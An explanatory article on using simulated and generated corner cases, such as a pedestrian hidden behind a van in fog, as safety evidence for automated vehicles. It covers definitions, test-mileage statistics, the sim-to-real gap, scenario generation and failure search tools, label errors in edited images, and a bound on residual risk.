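# Synthetic and Simulated Corner Cases as Safety Evidence

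## What is a synthetic corner case, and why is it offered as safety evidence?

A synthetic corner case is a rare and difficult situation that engineers generate by computer so that they can test a machine-learning system on it without waiting for it to happen. Most research on such cases concerns automated vehicles. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road from behind a parked van in fog. The team testing the car may have millions of recorded camera frames but almost none that combine the fog, the van and the pedestrian, and it cannot send people into traffic to collect more. So the team builds the street in a simulator, renders the images that the car's cameras would have received, feeds them to the driving software and checks whether the car brakes in time. If the car brakes in a thousand variants of the scene, the result looks like evidence of safety, and the developer may want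 to use it when deciding whether to put the car on the road.

### The basic terms

The *system under test* is whatever the team wants to assess, which may be one image-recognition model, the whole driving program or a complete vehicle. A *corner case* is a rare or unusual situation that this system is likely to handle badly. It is *synthetic* if a simulator, an image-altering program or a generative model produced it and no camera recorded it.

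Researchers define "corner case" in different ways. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, a set of workshop slides from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses a definition from software engineering, in which a corner case is a problem triggered by a combination of parameters and an edge case is one triggered by a single parameter. His example of a corner case combines a tight roundabout with low sun, a slippery surface and a cyclist on the motorway. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, instead define corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and that datasets rarely or never contain.

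Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that most definitions rest on examples of what humans find hard. They note that one earlier taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's existing systems for automated driving under limited conditions work only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case by the training data alone. If P is the distribution of images and labels in a model's training data, a new image x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. A corner case is therefore specific to a model and its data. For example, fog stops being a corner case for a model once a developer adds foggy images to its training set.

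This definition can exclude dangerous situations such as the pedestrian behind the van. Fog qualifies if the training images contain none, but a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle may well be in the training data. That situation is still dangerous because the car has to slow down before the pedestrian is visible. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases for later work. The broader definition is more useful for safety evidence, since the pedestrian is at risk whatever the dataset contains.

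The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that many corner cases are, by definition, things that a description of the domain would leave out. *Exposure* means how often a situation occurs in real operation, and it matters because risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, follows the vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262 in defining the risk of harm by the likelihood of a scenario and the severity of its consequences. A simulator can produce ten thousand scenes of a van in fog, but that number doesn't indicate how many a real car will meet.

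A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, describes its safety case as a formal explanation of how it determines that its cars are safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. The explanation covers the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results, including those from synthetic corner cases.

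### Kinds of corner case

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) presents a widely used classification that ranks corner cases from easiest to hardest to detect. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) gives everyday examples for a refined version of it. The lowest level covers pixel faults, such as a dead pixel, dirt on the lens or an overexposed picture. The next covers changes that affect the whole scene, such as a change of weather or a move from European to American roads. The object level covers unfamiliar objects, such as an animal. The scene level covers familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, such as people pictured on a billboard. The scenario level, which is the hardest, covers events that unfold over time, such as a person breaking a traffic rule or a car overtaking a cyclist.

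Bogdoll and colleagues illustrate the scenario level with three successive frames of an intersection. A pedestrian is visible in the first and third frames but hidden in the second. Someone who saw only the second frame would conclude that no pedestrian was there.

The level also determines how much of a synthetic case has to be realistic. An engineer can imitate a dead pixel by changing one value in an image. To imitate the pedestrian in the fog, the simulator has to scatter light plausibly, place the van where people park, and move the pedestrian the way pedestrians move, while the car's reactions change what its cameras record next.

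### Why real driving runs out

Developers wouldn't need synthetic corner cases if they could drive enough miles on real roads. Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing on each mile, independent of the others. The chance that it completes n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does complete them, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

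According to the statistical rule of three, if no adverse event occurs in n patients and n is above 30, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to use the rule when reporting operations with zero complications. By the same rule, a car developer who wants to show a failure rate below one in 10 million miles needs about 30 million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million miles.

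*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, even assuming perfect performance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. The report concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries, and that developers would have to find other methods.

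Prior knowledge can reduce the number of test miles required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) puts the requirement at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Such confidence might come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and is easier for engineers to verify. But this is a strong assumption to make before testing, and the assessor still has to justify it.

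Real mileage has also grown since 2016, when Kalra and Paddock cited about 1.3 million autonomous miles by Google's fleet. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but it shows that real data on injuries are no longer scarce in the cities where Waymo operates.

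According to Clubic's September 2026 article *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo still lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately. It has counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, far too few to analyse separately by conditions such as fog or parked vans. None of the cities in the analysis gets appreciable snow. The miles also accumulated after the cars had begun carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the original decision to allow passengers.

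Driving software also changes over time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that software changes can require new evidence. Waymo assesses readiness for each candidate release. On the strictest reading, the miles driven by last year's software put a bound only on that software's failure rate.

The problem is worst for a single rare situation. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car fails in fewer than one in a thousand encounters with a hidden pedestrian in fog. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 such encounters without a failure. If a car met this situation once every million miles (an invented figure, but not a pessimistic one), that would take three billion miles of driving. Synthetic corner cases are attractive because a simulator can run the 3,000 encounters in parallel, repeat them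 after every software update, and put nobody in danger. But the one-in-a-thousand bound then applies to the scenes as the simulator generates and renders them, and the developer needs a further argument to extend it to real roads.

### The reality gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues define the *reality gap* (also called the sim-to-real gap) as the difference between something observed in a simulated or synthetic setting and its real-world counterpart. This gap can lead to *false confidence*, when a system passes in simulation but fails in the same real situation, or to a *false alarm*, when it fails in the simulated situation but handles the real one.

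*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that tested an automated car both in simulation and at a physical site. The researchers made a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a vehicle-testing site in Concord, California. In the simulation, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They then picked cases from the results and repeated them at the site with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

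Of the cases the car passed in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and none led to a collision. The other 6.7% were unsafe on the track, so a team that relied on simulation alone would have wrongly judged them safe. Of the eight track runs of cases the car failed in simulation, three were safe, which made those simulated failures false alarms.

A false alarm leads engineers to look for a defect that exists only in the simulator, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. Engineers can't detect false confidence from the simulated result alone.

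How realistic a simulated image looks may not indicate whether the test reaches the right verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulated one and mark four visible differences: the general look of the image, the model of the vehicle, the road markings and the depiction of other road users. They add that the effect of these differences on the car's behaviour needs separate investigation.

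### From simulator to road

Developers can narrow the gap by making more of the test real, and the usual setups differ in which parts they leave simulated.

- In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs in a fully simulated world, so the street, the fog, the van, the pedestrian and the car's own motion are all computed.
- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car moves, perhaps across an empty lot, while its sensors receive simulated input.
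- In *mixed reality*, the real car's sensors observe its real surroundings and the test system inserts virtual objects, such as the pedestrian, into the live data.
- In *track testing*, the real car drives on a closed site among physical props, such as dummies and inflatable cars.
- In *road testing*, the car drives in public traffic and meets whatever happens to come along.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which components are real. Two teams may both report vehicle-in-the-loop results when one simulated the camera images and the other simulated only the surrounding traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record whether each of six components in an experiment was simulated or real: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer that runs the software.

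Even a test track is simpler than most public roads. The streets that Fremont and colleagues used had fresh paving, clear lane markings and a speed limit under 30 miles per hour. Success there is better evidence than success in a simulator, but it applies only to similar conditions.

### Three uses, and the one in dispute

Developers use synthetic corner cases as training data, as a way to find bugs and as evidence for releasing a system, and the standard a case must meet depends on the use. A synthetic training image is good enough if it improves the model's performance on real images, however artificial it looks. In bug finding, engineers can examine each simulated failure and discard the false ones, so finding one real defect may justify many false alarms. When developers argue for release, they rely on passes, which give engineers no crash to replay or defect to confirm on a track. If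 the simulated test was too easy, an unsafe car can produce the same passing result as a safe one.

Using synthetic corner cases for training can also interfere with using them for testing. If fog stops being a corner case once the model has trained on it, as Schmidt and colleagues' definition implies, a developer who trains on scenes from one generator and then tests on more scenes from it is no longer testing on corner cases. The car may have learned about that generator's fog but little about fog from any other source.

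Synthetic corner cases can support a release if their results transfer to the real world and the cases cover the situations that matter. Results transfer if a car that stopped for the rendered pedestrian would also have stopped for a real one in the same place. Coverage is uncertain because the test includes only situations somebody thought of, such as the pedestrian, the van and the fog. According to Kalisvaart's slides, some of the rare situations a car must handle before anyone approves it might not be foreseeable.

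## How are synthetic corner cases made?

A team can create a corner case, such as a pedestrian behind a van in fog, by writing the scene as a program, searching for versions of it that end in a crash, altering an existing image, rebuilding a recorded drive, or having people drive through a simulation until something goes wrong. These methods differ in which decisions they leave to a person and in how reliably they supply the correct answer, which the team needs to judge whether the system's output is right.

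Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies on corner cases for automated vehicles, 87 of which identify or generate them. They classed 54 of the 110 under machine learning and 36 under optimisation or search, and a study could fall under several headings. They found no explicit statement of what the corner cases were for in 40 of the studies.

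### Writing a scene as a program

The programming language Scenic lets an engineer generate many tests from one description, whereas placing every object in a simulated street by hand gives only one test. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the people and vehicles in them (*Scenic*, 2020). The engineer writes ranges and conditions instead of fixed values, and each run of the program draws one scene for the simulator to render.

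The engineer can also exclude scenes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes a "require" statement, which limits the program to scenes that meet a stated condition. For example, an engineer who wants a car well away from any intersection can write that as a condition instead of listing the stretches of road that qualify.

The hesitating pedestrian that Fremont and colleagues tested in simulation and on a track came from a short Scenic program. It fixes where the car and the pedestrian start and has the pedestrian walk in a straight line at 1 metre per second. It then draws three numbers, each uniformly from a range:

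- the start delay, between 7 and 15 seconds after the car begins to move
- the walking distance before the pedestrian hesitates, between 4 and 7 metres
- the hesitation time, between 1 and 3 seconds

One draw gave a delay of 10.54 seconds, a distance of 4.50 metres and a hesitation of 2.67 seconds. In that run, the pedestrian started to cross at 10.54 seconds, stopped in the road at about 15 seconds and walked on at about 17.7 seconds. The centre of the simulated car came within 2.23 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

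Apart from the three drawn numbers, people chose everything in this test, including the intersection, the ranges and the uniform distribution. Practical limits shaped some of the choices. The researchers first wanted the pedestrian to start moving when the car came within a certain distance, but the equipment that pulls the dummy across the real track couldn't do that, so they used a delay instead.

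*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) sets out four standard levels for describing a scenario. A functional scenario uses ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while a car turns right". An abstract scenario states the same thing formally. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario has a value for each parameter and is ready to run.

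The RoadLogic tool automates the step from an abstract scenario to concrete ones. In one example, the engineer writes only that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, passes it on the left and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead. A solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits, a motion planner turns the sequence into drivable paths, and a monitor discards any simulation that doesn't match the description. The engineer no longer has to specify how each car moves, but still has to think of the overtaking manoeuvre.

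How much a person must specify depends on the kind of corner case. *CornerSim* (Daoud, Bunel and Guériau, 2024) describes a tool built on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and lists what its user must supply. For dirt on the lens, the user describes the sensor and how the dirt is distributed. For an unfamiliar object, the user gives a location and the object's properties. For a child running into the street, the user gives a location, the position and speed of everyone involved, and a timeline of events.

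### Searching for failures

Random sampling uses most of its computing time on safe runs. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,294 cases from their program, and only 2% broke the safety rule. A search tool is meant to find cases that break the rule faster by learning from each run.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such toolkit. The engineer gives it a safety rule and either a Scenic program or a list of parameter ranges. VerifAI picks parameter values, runs the simulation and scores how far the run stayed from breaking the rule. It can then use the scores to choose the next values, for example by trying small variations on the runs that came closest to a violation. Its methods for choosing values range from random sampling to global optimisation. Shimanuki and colleagues found that researchers most often discuss genetic algorithms, which select the most critical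 test cases, combine their parameters and make small random changes.

The pedestrian test required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Each run's score was the smallest distance between them minus 2.5 metres. The run described above had a smallest distance of 2.23 metres and scored −0.27, a violation, while a run with a smallest distance of 5.45 metres scored +2.95. In this experiment, VerifAI sampled at random and did not use the scores to choose later samples. The researchers used the scores afterwards to pick failures, near-failures and clearly safe cases to test on the track.

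The rule is also a human choice, and it is rough because it measures distance from the car's centre. The test car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side was 0.95 metres from it. A pedestrian at the 2.5-metre limit is therefore about 0.4 metres from the car if in front of it, but about 1.55 metres away if beside it.

The 2% figure also depends on these choices. Suppose the researchers had let the start delay run from 7 to 23 seconds, and every crossing that began after 15 seconds had been safe. Half the draws would have come from the added range, and the share of unsafe cases would have fallen to about 1% with no change in the car. A search that steers towards failures raises the share, because it is designed to draw unsafe cases. Neither share estimates how often the car would fail on a road.

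This doesn't matter for finding defects. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The team, which included engineers from Boeing, then sorted the failures into types, confirmed their causes with further tests and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures.

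Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. The user first defines which states count as failures, such as a collision. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the search controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, choosing new values at every time step. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, gradually finds sequences that end in a crash.

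The reward balances two aims. In the crosswalk example in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a run that ends without a collision loses 100,000 points, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. The second part guides the search in early runs, when nothing has hit anything yet. The search also pays a penalty for unusual actions, based on their Mahalanobis distance from the average action. For a single quantity, such as acceleration in one direction, this distance is

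M = |a − μ| / σ,

where a is the chosen value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, the logarithm of an action's probability lies M²/2 below that of the average action. A crash that needs only a slight swerve and a small sensor error therefore scores better than one that needs a pedestrian to sprint backwards.

The pedestrian program fixes three numbers before the run begins, so it can't produce a person who changes pace in response to the car. Adaptive stress testing can, because it acts throughout the run, but it has far more values to search. Its results also depend on the averages and spreads the user assigned to pedestrians and sensors. If real pedestrians swerve more than the user assumed, the failure it identifies as most likely may not be the most likely one on the road.

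Lee also describes a version that looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it after an update to find situations that the old software handled but the new software doesn't.

### Altering an existing image

A team can also alter a picture of a street instead of building a simulated one. The simplest alterations are *common corruptions*, a standard set of image faults such as noise, blur, fog and compression damage. A program applies each fault at a severity from 1 to 5. For noise, it adds a random amount to every pixel, with larger amounts at higher severities. For fog, it blends a pale, cloudy pattern into the picture.

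The tester chooses only the fault and its level, so the method takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But the levels are program settings and do not correspond to measured visibility. The standard fog pattern also does not vary with distance, so it obscures a van 5 metres away as much as a building 100 metres away, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Experiments are needed to show whether results on such images predict performance in real weather.

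*Object insertion* adds an object to an image, such as a pedestrian cut from another photograph or rendered by computer. The engineer has to choose a plausible place for the figure, scale it to its distance, match the lighting and hide any part that objects in front of it would block. The program that pastes the figure can record its position as the new label.

*Diffusion-based editing* relies more on a generative model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to make an image, and a text prompt can guide the result. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of using such models to change the surroundings in a simulator's camera images, for example to a desert or a dust storm.

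- In *instruction-editing*, the model receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn" and may alter any part of the picture.
- In *inpainting*, the model also receives a mask that marks the road. It repaints everything outside the mask and leaves the road pixels as they were.
- In *inpainting with refinement*, a second model reworks the whole inpainted picture so that its parts match better. An outline of the original edges helps to keep the road in place.

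An image-editing model can make the test meaningless by altering the road, since a car that follows the original bend would then appear to steer wrongly. Baresi and colleagues therefore added an automatic check, in which a separate network marks the road in the original and edited images. The program scores how closely the two shapes match, from 0 to 1, and discards any edited image that scores below 0.9. The check rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and fewer than 1% of the inpainted ones. Few inpainted images fail because inpainting doesn't alter the road, but this also means that an inpainted dust storm leaves the road surface clear.

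The researchers also asked people whether the road was the same in each of 108 pairs of images, and the participants reached a consensus on 87 pairs. The check had accepted 51 of those 87, but people judged that the road had changed in three of the 51. The paper reports an error rate of 3%, which is three out of all 87 pairs. For someone who relies on the accepted images, the relevant rate is three out of 51, or about 6%.

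Diffusion models took one to two seconds per image, too slow for a simulated drive. The team therefore trained a smaller, faster network to imitate their output and connected it to the simulator, so that the car's steering affected the images it received next. In 108 simulations, cars driven by four lane-keeping programs left the lane or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 times under the simulator's existing weather and lighting.

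Instruction-editing produced 411 of the 600 failures (summed from the published results), and people rated its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations. The scenes may have been further from the programs' training data, which would make them useful corner cases, or their artificial look may have misled the programs, which would make some of the failures false alarms. The simulation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

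### Rebuilding a recorded drive

In *neural reconstruction*, a developer trains a neural network on the camera and laser data a car recorded over a whole drive. The network learns a three-dimensional model of the street that reproduces the recording when seen from the original positions. If the model represents moving objects separately, an engineer can shift a cyclist into the car's path, delete a vehicle or send the car along a different line, and the network renders what the sensors would have received. Baresi and colleagues cite UniSim as a system that turns a single recorded drive into a simulation of several sensors.

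An engineer can make a corner case by choosing a recorded drive and deciding which objects to move and how far. The streets, parked cars and light come from a real place, so nobody has to model them by hand. However, the recording limits the result. If the sensors captured only one side of a van and the engineer moves the car to where the other side would be visible, a neural network has to fill in that side.

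Baresi and colleagues argue against using neural simulators to test complete driving systems because they believe these simulators lack a physical model and can produce false failures by getting collisions wrong. The objection is strongest for world models, which generate the movement of the scene as well as its appearance. A team can avoid part of the problem by using a conventional physics simulator to compute the motion and a neural network only to generate the images, as Baresi and colleagues did with their edited scenes.

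### Driving by what a network perceives

Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022), in *A-Eye*, used human drivers to find corner cases. They built a test rig where two people, each with a steering wheel and a screen, control the same car in the CARLA simulator. One person, the semantic driver, sees only the output of a network that colours each pixel by its predicted class, such as road, car or pedestrian. If the network misses a pedestrian, the semantic driver can't see them and drives on. The other person, the safety driver, sees the normal simulated view and takes over when the situation becomes dangerous.

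Each time the safety driver takes over, the rig saves the last three seconds, and the operators record the reason, such as an overlooked pedestrian, an overlooked vehicle, a broken traffic rule or the driver's boredom. The researchers stopped training the network early so that it would make more mistakes, and the safety driver had to step in every 3.34 kilometres on average.

They selected 50 cases involving pedestrians from these drives, which gave 1,500 images, and swapped them into the training data in place of the same number of ordinary images. They then trained new networks in full and tested them on 21 other critical scenes, measuring how well the predicted pedestrian areas matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Networks trained on the original data scored 0.46, those trained with more ordinary pedestrians scored 0.54, and those trained with the corner cases scored 0.57.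 Most of the gain came from showing the network more pedestrians of any kind. On ordinary scenes, training with extra ordinary pedestrians did slightly better than training with corner cases, at 0.56 against 0.54.

The rig separates perception errors from driving errors because a person does the driving. However, the semantic drivers learned to ignore small patches that the network wrongly coloured as vehicles or pedestrians, so the rig recorded fewer of the sudden stops that such patches might cause in an automated car.

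### When the label no longer fits

To mark an answer as right or wrong, testers need a label for what the image really shows. A simulator can supply one because it stores the position and type of every object, but someone still has to decide which objects to label. For example, the simulator has a position for a pedestrian behind a van even if the camera can't see them yet. CornerSim's labelling program therefore removes objects that are invisible to the sensor.

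Simulator labels can also follow different conventions from hand-drawn ones. Daoud and colleagues compared 2,000 of their simulated images with Cityscapes, a hand-labelled dataset of real street scenes. The simulated images contained about 41 labelled buildings each, compared with 2.6 in Cityscapes, and the average building was far smaller. Daoud and colleagues suggest that human labellers may have drawn one outline around several buildings, while the simulator gave each building its own identifier. A network trained on the hand-drawn labels could therefore score lower in the simulator because it follows their convention.

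When a team edits or generates images, it usually keeps the original label and assumes the label is still correct. *DILLEMA* (2025) used diffusion models to edit images and had people check that assumption. It held in 299 of 300 cases for ordinary object photographs. For driving scenes, people agreed that the road was still there after the edit in 98.9% of usable answers, and that vehicles were still there in 100%. For pedestrians, they agreed in 11 of 13 usable answers (84.6%). That sample is too small for a reliable rate, but pedestrians are the most important objects to preserve in a safety test.

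Riccio and Tonella (2022) did an earlier and larger check on image classifiers in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs, and kept only images that the classifier got wrong. They called an image valid if a person could confidently give it some label from the task. Two automatic checkers rated 84% of the images valid, and their ratings matched those of 220 human assessors 78% of the time.

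A valid image can still have the wrong label. The five generators all started from the digit 5. People judged 90% of the house numbers produced by one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. In one image, people saw a clear 1, so the test would count the correct answer "1" as an error. Across the five generators, an average of only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. The automatic checkers could not catch this because they measure whether an image resembles the training data, and a well-formed 1 does.

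Newer generators can still produce images that are invalid or no longer show what they were meant to show. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared diffusion models with two older kinds of generator, and 364 people judged the images that a classifier had misclassified. With the larger of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced 73 such images of pizza. People judged all of them valid, and 63 still showed pizza. For house numbers, it produced 95 misclassified images. People judged 22 of these valid, and only four still showed the original digit, so people could confirm only four of the 95 apparent classifier errors.

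These rates look much worse than the 299 out of 300 in *DILLEMA*, partly because the images were chosen differently. *DILLEMA* sampled from all its edited photographs, while the other two studies examined only apparent failures, where wrong labels are more common. Suppose a generator makes the labels wrong on 20 of 1,000 images, and the classifier correctly identifies what those 20 show but makes 20 real mistakes on the rest. The test then reports 40 failures, half of them false, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

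*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) showed that invalid images can also inflate test coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) counts how often people cannot decide whether an image has kept its label, and treats a high share as a possible sign of nonsensical images. But people are also unsure what they see in real fog, so a team that discards every image its assessors are unsure about may lose the scenes in which a pedestrian is hardest to see.

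Wrong labels can also turn failures into passes. If an editing model adds a pedestrian to the road and nobody updates the label, a network that misses the pedestrian still matches the label and passes. Reviewing the failures would never reveal this mistake, so a developer who relies on passes needs people to check a random sample of the passed images too.

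## What must be true for a passed synthetic test to say anything about the road?

A car that stops in all 3,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian hidden in fog has shown a low failure rate, but only in that simulator. To conclude from this and similar tests that the car is safe enough on the road, the developer has to rely on four premises:

1. Each case could occur on a real road, and its label is correct.
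2. The system reacts to each case as it would to the real counterpart.
3. The developer has weighted the cases by their exposure on real roads.
4. The situations that the generator leaves out are rare or harmless.

### What the premises require

Wrong labels can hide real failures, and so can impossible scenes, which can lower the measured failure rate. Suppose a developer tests a car on 1,000 scenes, half of which could never occur, perhaps because the pedestrian floats above the road. If the car passes all the impossible scenes and fails 10 of the other 500, its overall failure rate is 1%, but its failure rate on the scenes that could occur is 2%.

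A synthetic scene must lead the system to make the same safety-relevant mistakes as the real scene would. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of an emergency-braking system with one car close ahead and another far away in the rain. If the system misses the distant car in the synthetic image but sees it in the real one, the mismatch is harmless because the system doesn't need to brake for that car yet. But if it sees the near car only in the synthetic image, it passes the test and would miss the car on the road.

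A neural network can react differently to a photorealistic synthetic image than to the real one, because tiny pixel differences can change its output. According to Cheng and colleagues, the same reaction is guaranteed only if the two images differ by less than the smallest amount that could change the network's output.

A model's reactions to real and synthetic data also have to match in individual cases. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) proposes that a safety case show both that a model's average performance is sufficiently similar on real and synthetic data and that the model perceives the two kinds of data similarly. The averages could match even if the model did better on synthetic fog than on real fog, because it might do worse on synthetic sunshine than on real sunshine. A developer who looked only at the averages would then be too confident about the model's performance in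 real fog.

Estimates of how often a corner case occurs on the road have to come from outside the simulator. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that testers typically use real-world data or expert knowledge to decide how likely each disturbance should be. Both are likely to be weakest for corner cases, since a developer with plenty of data on them would have less need to simulate them.

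The last premise also needs outside information, because running a generator more often doesn't reveal what it can't produce. Some omissions are harmless. A generator may be unable to produce fallen trees, for example, but a car that stops for any large obstacle would stop for a tree too. The developer still has to give a reason to believe the car would stop.

### A bound on the risk

The four premises fit into one formula. Let an encounter be any occasion on which the car has to respond to another road user or an obstacle, and let R be the probability that an encounter is a rare one and ends in failure. Then

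R ≤ Σ p(c) · s(c) + p(M) · d + p(U),

where the sum runs over all the cases c that the generator covers, and

- p(c) is the share of all encounters that are of type c
- s(c) is the system's failure rate on case c in simulation
- p(M) is the share of all encounters that are rare and that the generator covers, i.e. the sum of the p(c)
- d is the largest amount by which the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one in any covered case
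- p(U) is the share of all encounters that are rare and that the generator omits

The formula follows from two pessimistic assumptions. In each covered case, the real failure rate is at most s(c) + d, so the developer assumes it equals that maximum. In each omitted case, the developer has no test result and assumes the car always fails.

In an example with invented numbers, one encounter in 10,000 is a rare one that the generator covers, and one in 100,000 is a rare one that it omits. The car fails 1% of the simulated cases, and its real failure rate is at most 5 percentage points higher.

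| Source of risk | Calculation | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Failures seen in simulation | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 |
| Reality gap | 0.0001 × 0.05 | 5 |
| Omitted situations | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Total | 0.000016 | 16 |

The simulated failure rate accounts for only one sixteenth of the bound. If engineers fixed every failure the simulator found, the bound would fall from 16 to 15 per million. If they instead extended the generator to cover half of the omitted situations, and the car did as well on the new cases as on the old ones, the bound would fall to about 11. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely but leave the other two terms unchanged.

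Mistakes about exposure can matter more than either improvement. If the covered cases are three times as common on real roads as the developer assumed, the first two terms triple and the bound rises to 28 per million.

The true risk may be far below the bound. If the car fails in only one in ten omitted situations, they contribute 1 failure per million instead of 10. But the developer can't use the lower number without evidence about the omitted situations.

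The value of d is also hard to establish. If the car never fails a case in simulation, showing that d is at most 5 points for that case requires showing that the car's real failure rate is at most 5%. By the rule of three, that takes about 60 real runs without a failure. And d has to hold for every covered case, including those nobody has staged. The developer could replace d with the average shortfall, weighted by exposure, and the bound would still hold. That average is easier to estimate, but it requires accurate exposure figures.

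Cheng and colleagues face the same difficulty when they tune a generator with pairs of real and synthetic images. They have to assume that the tuning carries over to scenes without a real counterpart, and corner cases often have none. They leave testing this assumption to later work.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar bound for a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The paper requires 99.99% confidence that the component misses at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. To meet this requirement in a test with 100,000 representative street images, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs.

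They then subtract from the allowance the failures that the test can't detect. They assume that 0.05% of the component's use falls outside its intended scope, for example because the car has entered France or because Germany has redesigned its signs, and they count all such use as failures. This leaves about 0.15%. They also assume that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that every wrong label hides a miss. This leaves 0.05%, a quarter of the original allowance, before counting any signs the component misses in the test.

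Their formula has no term for the reality gap because they assume that the test images represent real use. A developer who used synthetic images would also have to subtract the gap.

Kläs and colleagues also show how a developer can recover some of the allowance. A satellite-navigation check could detect when the car has left Germany, so that the car stops relying on the component. But they doubt that anyone can measure how well more general detectors of unfamiliar input work, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope. They think it is easier to estimate how often out-of-scope use occurs, because developers can draw on past usage data and expert experience, though statistics alone are usually not enough.

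### Why a failure is easier to confirm than a pass

If the simulated car hits the pedestrian in the fog, engineers can stage the scene on a track with a dummy. One collision on the track confirms the defect, because it shows that the situation is possible and that the real system reacts badly to it. The engineers don't need to know what else the generator omits or how common the situation is, although knowing how common it is would help them decide how urgently to fix the problem.

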